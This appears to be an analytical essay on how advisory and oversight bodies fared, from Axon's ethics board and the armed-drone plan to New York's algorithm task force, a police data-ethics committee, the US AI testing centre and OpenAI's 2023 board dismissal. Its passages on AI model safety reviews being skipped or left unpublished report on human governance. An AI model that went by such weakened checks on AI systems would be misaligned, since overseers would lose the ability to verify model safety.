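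The members had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use, but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards for it. They also had not yet explained to Axon their vote on the police drone. They begged the company to wait and quickly wrote a statement calling its decision "deeply regrettable". Every member supported the statement, including the four who had favoured the police pilot.

Axon went ahead on 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, when its chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed keeping drones in school ceilings. After an alarm, a remote pilot could launch them and find the gunman through the school's cameras. Members objected that many school gunmen wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that drones can't open doors. The company suggested cutting holes in the doors. Members also said they had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which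 the plan would bring into schools.

Smith defended himself to the Associated Press, whose stories appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said Axon had launched no product and might still abandon the idea. He said he wanted to raise it while people remembered Uvalde, because in six months they would think more about what could go wrong than about the problem. He denied trying to profit from the shootings, although Axon's share price rose on the news. He also denied ignoring his advisers, saying, "Our board is not a whitewash." Axon had posted their dissent on Twitter shortly after its own announcement.

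Smith's argument that there was no product answers only half of the complaint. Axon had promised to consult the board before a launch and to let it discuss the pros and cons when "considering" a risky technology. Smith had announced on Twitter that Axon was "officially beginning development". Two days' notice of a public announcement gave the board little chance to discuss whether to begin. Smith's wish to act before opinion shifted is also an odd reason to bypass an ethics board, whose job was to think about what could go wrong.

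Nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published on 6 June, they wrote that they had joined "understanding that we are advisory only", but had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. At least one of the nine must have voted for the police pilot, because only eight members had voted against it. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, voted for the pilot and later resigned. She thought the school plan fanciful and emotional, and losing the earlier vote cannot have been her grievance.

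Axon paused the project on the Sunday, a day before the members published their statement, according to Barrett (2022) in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, or on the Monday, according to the Associated Press. Even if the pause was on the Sunday, the resignations probably came first, since Smith said in announcing it that he regretted that some members had "chosen to withdraw". He also acknowledged, in a fuller version of the announcement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), that the company's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it "to move quickly".

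### What Axon did next

The board disbanded soon after the resignations, and in September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup's 2023 investigation, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, found that an Axon executive vice president led the new council, which advised on a limited number of products a year. Axon called the council independent but would not make its members available for interviews. The council's operating principles and reports were not on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

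Axon kept pursuing armed drones. In January 2023 Smith was again discussing the idea of using them in schools with teachers and policymakers. That July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the armed-drone work, complaining that Axon had replaced its advisers with a council whose advice Smith had still not promised to follow. In reply, Axon estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. Axon said in its 2022–23 annual report that it had not shipped any Taser drones.

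Drones have since become a large part of Axon's business. In November 2026 Axon agreed to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a deal worth $1.2 billion (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon promotes the drones as a way to respond faster to urgent calls, a very different use from firing Tasers in classrooms. But an advisory board at one company has no control over its competitors, and another company has taken up something close to Smith's idea. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that schools in three American states planned to install drones in the 2026–27 school year that would confront gunmen with pepper spray and strobe lights.

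Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the company and police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that check faces against two watch lists with 7,065 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. About 50 officers wore the cameras. Analysts examined any matches later, and the officers did not see them. Smith called this early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate, but Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. In 2019 the board had advised against any deployment until the technology performed equally well across races.

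### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health unit in February 2016. Its main product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients so that it could build and run the app. Most of these patients knew nothing about the arrangement. The magazine *New Scientist* revealed its scale in April 2016.

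The unit also appointed a panel of unpaid Independent Reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament. Richard Horton, the editor of the *Lancet*, was also a member. The reviewers had access to the unit's staff and documents, a budget to commission their own investigations, and the right to publish an annual report, but they had no power to stop anything the unit did. Because they could hire someone to check what DeepMind told them, they relied less on the company's own account than most advisory bodies do.

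For their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers hired a security firm to test DeepMind's systems. The firm found some weaknesses, none critical. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for being unclear in its early agreement with the Royal Free and for doing too little to involve the public. To put these failings in context, they noted that some doctors were sending each other patients' scans over Snapchat.

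The most serious finding about DeepMind's work with the Royal Free hospital came from Britain's data protection regulator, not the review panel. Two days before the panel reported, the regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law when it handed over the records, partly because it had not told patients enough. The panel had largely left that question to the regulator, which was already investigating. The hospital had signed the original agreement in 2015, before the panel existed. A research ethics board normally reviews a study before it starts, but this panel began its work after DeepMind already had the data.

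The second report, in June 2018, was more pointed. The reviewers warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much monopoly power, because its contracts could require other companies' software to reach hospital data through DeepMind's servers. They wanted a clearer explanation of how the unit planned to make money. They also asked how it could protect itself if its parent company, Alphabet, later told it to do something it had promised not to do.

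Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. It said the panel had suited a unit focused on Britain but was unlikely to suit a global effort. DeepMind maintained that patient data would stay under the hospitals' control, and moving a small team to a company that could sell its app worldwide was a reasonable business decision. But the panel ended just as the question it had raised about Alphabet became urgent. Its members had correctly and publicly identified the main risk but could do nothing about it.

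### Google's council of nine days

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to consider hard questions under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of its discussions. A separate group of senior Google executives already handled the most difficult decisions internally.

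More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James from the council. James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had opposed legal protections for transgender people. Some critics also objected to the inclusion of a drone company's head, given the recent row over the Pentagon. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on 30 March. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google dissolved it, saying it could not function as planned "in the current environment".

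Supporters of James's appointment could reasonably argue that a council meant to represent public opinion should include conservatives. Her opponents thought that someone who rejected equal treatment for a vulnerable group should not advise on whether algorithms treat people fairly. Google had chosen all eight people itself and announced them together, and it had no nominating process to point to when a choice proved unpopular. Axon's board had also faced complaints about its composition, but it had met, recruited more members and begun to publish before its most serious crisis.

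The council collapsed before Google could control its agenda, leave it short of information or ignore its recommendations, so none of the usual explanations of failed oversight fits this case well. Had it lasted, it might have turned out weak in all three ways, since four meetings a year give outsiders little chance to follow a company of Google's size.

### The board DeepMind asked for

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, press reports said that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Neither company ever published the board's members, its rules or any decisions. Journalists were still asking about it three years later. In 2017 DeepMind announced a research group on ethics and society, which was separate from the promised board.

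In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" gave an ethics board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, meaning a system able to match people across most intellectual tasks. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that met only once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk came away unimpressed, according to a former aide. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had failed in a long attempt to win more independence from Google, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee its AI work.

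If Hodson's account is right, this board had by far the greatest formal power of the four. But that power applied to a technology that did not yet exist, and outsiders can't tell whether its members ever received regular information or would have recognised the moment to act. A board that can use its power only once, at some undefined point in the future, may have very little influence in the meantime. Secrecy also removed the pressure that publicity put on Axon. Outsiders could not object if the board stopped meeting, because they didn't know when it was supposed to meet.

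### Would a binding vote have helped?

| Body | Formal power | Agenda and information | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Advice only | Set much of its own agenda, good access, two days' notice of the school plan | Nine of 12 resigned, then it disbanded |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | Advice only | Broad access, own budget, right to publish | DeepMind closed it as the unit moved to Google |
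| Google's external council, 2019 | Advice only | Never met | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | Reportedly control over future general AI | Never disclosed | Never disclosed |

Axon's case supports both of the main explanations. The company bypassed the board's agenda, and even if it had waited for the board's advice, it could have ignored it. A binding vote against the police pilot would have stopped that pilot but not necessarily the school plan, which Smith could have presented as a different project at an earlier stage. To stop both, the board would have needed a rule that Axon could not begin developing any armed drone without the board's consent, similar to the veto that research ethics boards have over new studies.

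With such a rule, the veto would have been strong, because the majority preferred no drone to even the most careful pilot and so had no reason to fear refusing. But Axon told the board about ION while still working out whether the idea was feasible, and the members thought such early involvement essential. If the board could have stopped the project, Axon might have waited until it had a finished product and customers asking for it. Adams and Ferreira's argument about friendly boards predicts this kind of caution. A duty to consult at a fixed early stage would limit it, but Axon had already accepted a version of that duty, and nobody could enforce it.

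Secure tenure would have mattered more to DeepMind Health's reviewers than a veto over the product. They could perhaps have used a veto to insist on different contracts, but unless it also covered the reorganisation, Google could still have absorbed the unit and closed the panel. The hospitals were better placed to prevent this because DeepMind needed their data. They could have required in their contracts that an independent panel continue for as long as the app handled patient records, whichever part of Alphabet ran it, but no such clause kept the panel open.

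A binding vote would not have helped Google's council while its membership was in dispute. It might have made the dispute worse, because people care more about who sits on a body that can block decisions. DeepMind's secret board reportedly already had that power.

Control over whether an oversight body exists should be treated as a separate power. It can affect members even if the overseen party rarely uses it. Members who want to keep their access may soften a report or leave out a difficult subject if they suspect that the company could close the panel next year. There is no sign that DeepMind's reviewers did this, since their second report was tougher than their first. The panel closed soon afterwards, which does not prove retaliation, but reviewers at the next company will know that it happened.

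### What resigning achieved

Axon paused its school plan within four days of announcing it, although a year of careful advice had not held the company back for three weeks. Public resignation was clearly the board's most effective way to influence Axon, but it's less clear why it worked. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Axon would gain 10 by going ahead and lose 15 from a mass resignation. If Smith thought resignation had a 50% chance, the expected loss was 7.5, so he would go ahead. Once the members had resigned, Axon had already lost the 15, and pausing would not bring them back. Axon then had a reason to pause only if pausing would limit further damage, for instance with customers, investors or its own staff. On this view, the resignations worked because they kept a damaging story in the news.

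Threatening to resign would have been more useful than resigning, but Axon either did not expect resignations or was willing to accept them. On the Friday, board member Ryan Calo told the Associated Press that he wouldn't be surprised if people resigned. Smith replied that he hoped they would not, and spent part of the day answering questions about the drones on Reddit. By then, retreating would have been embarrassing. A threat before the announcement might have had a better chance of working, although the board had only two days to organise one and had already pleaded with Smith to wait.

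The pause also did Axon little harm. Smith said that delivery had always been a few years off, and he was promoting the idea again within about seven months. The resignations therefore caused some delay, drew a good deal of public attention, and probably made the company more cautious about announcing such products. They may also have warned other companies, though there is no good way to measure that.

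By resigning, the members lost their access to Axon. Their confidentiality agreements still applied, so their 2023 report could discuss only what Axon had already made public. The less independent council that replaced them had published nothing on Axon's website, according to The Markup. Staying might not have preserved much influence, given how Axon had treated their advice, and a board that accepts anything its company does gives the company a reputation it has not earned. But a board can use resignation as leverage only once. When Axon later began testing face recognition in Edmonton, Friedman called through a reporter for the company to release its accuracy evaluations, which he could have requested directly as a board member.

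## Public bodies: New York's task force, an English police committee and the US testing centre

New York City convened its Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018 to advise on its agencies' algorithms. Axon's advisers knew which drone they were voting on, but the task force's members worked for almost 11 months before officials offered to show them an algorithm. The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, regularly sees specific tools. Neither body has had a veto, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much information matters when formal power is equally low. The US government's testing centre for AI models has no veto either, and its recent troubles concern whom it reports to and who can read its results.

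### New York's missing list

The task force began as a much stronger proposal, a bill that James Vacca, chair of the city council's technology committee, introduced in August 2017. It would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that publishing the code might not be feasible and could help people game the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" written as an unofficial counterpart to the city's own, traces what happened next. It came from the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force.

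A later draft of the bill would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use and the purpose of each. In December 2017, after negotiations, the council dropped that requirement too and kept only a task force. The council passed the bill 47 to 0, and Local Law 49 took effect in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects. These included which systems deserve scrutiny, how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them, and how the city could find out whether a system disadvantages particular groups. The mayor appointed every member. All three co-chairs were city officials, as were about a third of the other 17 members.

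Members repeatedly asked which systems the agencies were using. At a council hearing on 4 April 2019, the chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said that the city did not plan to produce a list for the task force or the public. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the same hearing that the city had not identified "even a single system", and that officials had suggested only the day before that two examples might follow at some point (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). The city had also made the task force abandon its "ADS Cards", a form that asked the people who build and run a system for specific details about it, and the two members said they still didn't know why.

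Officials gave several reasons for the lack of examples. Local Law 49 covers any computerised algorithm that agencies use to "make or assist in making decisions", and The Verge's *New York City’s algorithm task force is fracturing* reports that officials said this could include a calculator. They also cited privacy and security. The co-chairs thought a full list would take too much work, according to an article that Low (2019) reposted.

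The definition was too broad, and members argued about it for months without agreeing on a better one. But a vague definition mainly causes trouble in borderline cases. An algorithm assigning pupils to schools was clearly relevant, whether or not calculators counted. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. Security is a better reason for withholding details than for refusing to name any systems. Stoyanovich and Barocas argued that members could not weigh such risks in the abstract.

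### What the law entitled members to see

Under Local Law 49, members were to advise on the city's systems, but they had no right to demand information, and no agency had to tell them what those systems were. The law also specified that it did not require any disclosure that would break another law, interfere with police work, endanger the public or reveal proprietary information.

However, nothing in the law barred the city from showing information to task force members. One clause let the chair limit attendance at meetings that might involve confidential material, which suggests that the council expected the task force to see some. Another called for a way to inform the public about "each agency automated decision system", which is hard to design without knowing what the systems are. Richardson found no record of city officials saying, when the council dropped the public list, that listing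 systems would be outside the task force's job.

The power explanation is partly right here, because a right to information is itself a formal power, and the task force lacked it. A veto would have been little use to members who did not know what to veto. Stoyanovich and Barocas instead wanted the council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give members legal authority to request them. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fall-back was continued secrecy, so officials who preferred secrecy had no need to bargain.

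The city also seems to have controlled much of the agenda. Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who had represented a Muslim civil rights group on the task force, told the hearing that officials often gave members a ready-made list of items. According to *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (Cahn and O'Sullivan, 2019), an outside foundation wrote policy language for members to ratify and had begun drafting the report. The foundation's role ended after members complained.

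A city spokesman later replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events, and had "completely misrepresented the facts". Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reports both sides. Three appearances are little basis for describing how a task force worked over many months, so Cahn's account of the agenda deserves some caution. His complaint about missing information is much more reliable, because two members who were still serving made it independently.

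### Four examples and a general report

Members eventually examined four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after the city had worked out a procedure for legal review. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) mentions these systems, and briefings from a dozen agencies and offices, in its final report, published that November.

Whittaker told The Verge that the agencies' presentations felt more like sales pitches (*NYC's algorithm task force was 'a waste,' member says*, 2019). The agencies may well have chosen examples that made them look good. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also selects what the judge sees, but the judge at least knows how the prosecutor selects it. Outsiders can't easily check Whittaker's impression. The journalist Todd Feathers filed a public records request for the briefing papers (*NYC ADS Task Force briefing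 documents*) and was still waiting for them in 2024.

The task force recommended a central office to guide agencies, a set of questions for deciding which systems matter most, and publication of information "where legally permissible", starting with the most important systems. It did not recommend changing any particular system. Some members wanted the new office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report included only what members could agree on. A consensus rule can favour the party being overseen, even if it looks fair. About a third of the members were city employees, so agencies had many chances to block proposals they didn't want.

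Members who favoured keeping the report general argued, reasonably, that technology would change and that a precise rule might imply more certainty than they had. But Whittaker objected, in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". If so, the lack of information had deprived the city of most of the benefit of appointing experts.

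The mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on the day the report came out. A week later, Councilman Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring yearly reports on the systems agencies use. A version became law in 2022, and the city has since published annual lists of algorithmic tools. The lists may miss some tools because each agency still reports on itself. But they weaken the earlier argument that a list was impractical, and they came from a legal duty to disclose, much like the one the council had dropped in 2017.

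### How projects reach the West Midlands committee

Across most of England, an elected Police and Crime Commissioner holds the local chief constable to account. The West Midlands commissioner set up the data ethics committee in 2019, soon after the force had created a Data Analytics Lab. The lab's staff build tools that, for example, identify crime hotspots or estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The committee gives both the commissioner and the chief constable independent advice on the lab's work, according to *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019).

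The most detailed account of the committee comes from Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. A project reaches the committee in roughly this way:

1. The lab and a senior police officer write a briefing paper, which members receive with the agenda before a quarterly meeting.
2. The lab's staff present the project and members question them.
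3. The committee recommends approval, approval with minor or major amendments, or rejection. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue something already in use.
4. The lab considers the advice and returns to a later meeting with an update. A tracking document records the committee's questions and recommendations.

The chief constable makes the final operational decisions. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the commissioner's office provides its staff. Its meetings are private, but most of its papers and minutes appear on the commissioner's website unless the subject is sensitive.

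The police still decide most of what the committee sees. Its main remit is the lab's work, so a tool that another department bought could go unreviewed, although the committee has also looked at projects from outside the lab. Members come from law, computer science, philosophy and other fields, but they rely mostly on the police for information.

Two published documents show the limits of this arrangement. In March 2020 a member thought that a national project on modern slavery might need outside legal advice. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *26032020 EC Responses and Advice* (2020) gives the written reply that the existing advice came from the legal service West Midlands Police shares with a neighbouring force. The respondent knew of no precedent for asking an external organisation and did not see what it would achieve. The police lawyers may well have been right about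 the law, but they were advising on a project their own employer wanted.

Four years later, the committee's chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. Those present thought this would be valuable and suggested proposing it to the force, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). Police attendance matters because the lab's data scientists can explain how a model works, but an officer can better explain what police will do to the people it picks out. Oswald and colleagues concluded that such a committee will succeed only if operational officers explain that context.

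### Did the police follow the advice?

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people: 10 committee members, 6 from the lab and the police, and 10 community representatives. They also read the committee's papers and tried to compare its advice with the design of six projects. They found that a committee like this can improve police AI and help officers understand the ethical and scientific problems, provided it has a clear role and visible support from the chief constable and the commissioner.

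Marion Oswald led this study of a committee she has chaired since it began. The team took some precautions, such as anonymising the interviews and including researchers from several universities. The interviews are also better evidence of how advice influenced a project than of how often it did.

A simple success rate would be hard to interpret. Only two of the six projects had a live dashboard that officers could use, and one of those was still a trial version. The other four may not show that the committee was cautious, because the lab often brings early ideas that it will drop if the technical problems prove too difficult. A project that stopped after a critical meeting might have stopped regardless. A success rate could also understate the committee's influence, because the minutes would not show what the lab's staff left out in anticipation of objections.

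One of the two live tools checks for offending by people within the organisation. For confidentiality reasons, the police did not show its dashboard even to the researchers.

### The violence predictor

The committee also reviewed tools from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led with Home Office funding. One tool was meant to identify people who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. Officers could then, in principle, offer them help before anyone got hurt.

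Whether such a tool is acceptable depends heavily on its precision, the share of the people it flags who really go on to offend. This is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of all its classifications that are correct. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 will commit a serious violent offence, and that a tool flags 200 people, including 30 of those 100. Then:

- its precision is 30 / 200 = 15%, so 170 of the people it flags are false alarms;
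- it misses 70 of the 100 future offenders;
- it correctly leaves 9,730 people alone, so its accuracy is (30 + 9,730) / 10,000 = 97.6%.

A briefing paper could truthfully describe this tool as almost 98% accurate, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. A committee given only the accuracy figure can't judge whether the intrusion is justified.

In August 2020, *Wired* reported a more basic problem with the tool itself. Its developers had found a coding error in how they defined the training data. They had claimed a precision of up to 75%, but after they corrected the error it was below 20%. Of every 100 people the tool flagged, more than 80 would have been false alarms, instead of the 25 or so that the earlier figure implied. Police never used the tool in operations, and they stopped developing it in that form.

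Any ethical advice that relied on the 75% figure concerned a tool that did not exist. Members working from briefing papers had little chance of finding the mistake, however closely they read. The police committee had no independent statistician of the kind clinical trials use, and no money to hire one.

The English committee had staff on the project who reported their own error, and it published its papers, which is how the press learned of the error. That is a real advantage over New York, where members could not have discussed a flaw in a system whose name they didn't know. But the case is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the police gave up very little by stopping a tool that its developers had already found didn't work. A better test would be a tool that worked well when members still thought it wrong to use.

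### Why two cases cannot settle it

| | New York's task force | West Midlands committee |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Advice only | Advice only |
| What members saw | No city systems for almost 11 months, later four | Papers and presentations on particular projects |
| Stage of the systems | Already in use | From early ideas to tools ready for use |
| Lifespan | About 18 months | Permanent, meeting quarterly |
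| Origin | A council bill that officials had resisted | An initiative of the commissioner and the police |
| Result | One set of general recommendations | Repeated advice on individual tools |

Both bodies could only advise, but the one that examined individual tools gave specific advice, as the information explanation predicts. It seems safe to conclude that review can be useful without a veto. It is less clear that better information made the police change what they did, because specific advice can still have no effect.

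The comparison is weak because, as the table also shows, the two bodies differed in several ways besides information, and any of these could also explain the results. The West Midlands committee had years to learn its job. It usually advised on tools that the lab was still building, when changes are easier and less embarrassing. New York's agencies had systems in daily use, and listing them could have led to lawsuits and bad publicity. Adams and Ferreira's argument about friendly boards also applies here, since a data scientist may want a committee's help with a half-finished model, but an agency gains little by showing critics a finished one.

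The origin of each body is probably the most serious problem. A police force that agrees to show outsiders its tools may already be more willing to take advice. Giving the same papers to a committee that the police had fought against might achieve much less. The bodies also differed somewhat in formal power. The West Midlands committee belongs to the office of a commissioner who can remove the chief constable after a set procedure, so ignoring the committee's advice could be riskier than its advisory status suggests. New York's task force reported to the mayor, whose own agencies it was reviewing, although the council also received its report.

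A fairer test would compare bodies with similar origins, or follow one body before and after a change in what it was entitled to see. New York nearly provided the second kind of test, but the law dissolved the task force 60 days after it reported, before the city had to produce yearly lists.

### The American testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the part of the US Commerce Department that assesses new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It works on far more powerful systems than the other two bodies do, and its staff can test models themselves instead of relying on a briefing paper.

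But the centre's access to models depends on the companies' consent. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow its guidelines on testing. In September 2026 President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. A company that dislikes the centre's findings could therefore cooperate less, which gives the centre a reason to avoid offending companies.

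*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News and dated 8 November 2026, reports that the government hired a director for the US testing centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since, and the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which also tests Anthropic's models.

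The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Publication is one of the few ways a body without a veto can put pressure on a company, as the AstraZeneca trial's monitoring board found. When the centre keeps its results private, a company with a dangerous model has to worry only about what officials will do.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and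 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. An assessment may have more effect if it reaches someone the president listens to than if it is only posted on a website, and a small office without a permanent director probably needs a patron. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had asked for the findings to be changed.

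The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". None of the reporting shows that anyone altered or suppressed a particular finding, but this is only mildly reassuring while the centre publishes nothing.

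## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of November 2023

Unlike the public bodies above, which could only advise, OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, jurors heard testimony from Altman and former directors and executives, some of it on video.

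### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017 its founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They created one in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. The nonprofit's board kept full legal control of the business. The directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft had no board seat.

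Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were McCauley, Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Adam D'Angelo (who runs the website Quora). A majority took four votes, so the outsiders needed the vote of one insider to dismiss Altman.

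Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman, said in a pretrial deposition that he had considered the removal for at least a year. He said he had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive shares more information with a friendly board. OpenAI looks like a counterexample, because the best-known complaint about missing information dates from when the board was friendlier.

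### What the directors say they were not told

That complaint concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes another account of her testimony, in which she first heard of the release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. She did not hear the news from Altman in either account.

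Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She now works for Musk's Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Toner's evidence is stronger because she gave the same account in a podcast interview two years before the trial (Fortune, 2024).

Altman has a reasonable defence here. Staff reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use the model behind it since March 2022. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But a board that hears only about the launches managers consider important depends on those managers' judgement. Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors had the same problem with safety reports.

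A more serious complaint concerns safety reviews by OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board, which examined new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever had described a matching episode in a memo to the outside directors.

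If Murati is right, Altman misled an executive about a safety check, but that doesn't establish that he misled the board. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the review. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer's answer, which is relevant only if that assumption is true, was that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe.

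In the 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of giving directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes several times (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). As a result, she said, they could not tell how well those processes worked. She did not say in the interview which statements were inaccurate, so this accusation is harder to assess than the one about ChatGPT.

The directors' complaints about financial interests vary in strength:

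- Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Owning a fund does not necessarily mean profiting from it, but directors need to know about the ownership before they can ask.
- Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he once ran, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He has said repeatedly that he owns no shares directly.
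- Zilis worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. But they had disclosed their investments to the board, so this was a conflict of interest that directors knew about.

McCauley said of the combined effect of such episodes, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner also attributed the dismissal to a pattern rather than a single cause.

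Altman rejected this picture, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). That answer is candid, but it doesn't help much with the specific accusations.

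### A memo full of one colleague's screenshots

The three outside directors eventually got information that had not passed through Altman. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. He sent them the memo as a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

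Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever also included claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs that he had heard only from her. He never spoke to several of the people whose experiences he described, and said this was because it hadn't occurred to him. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

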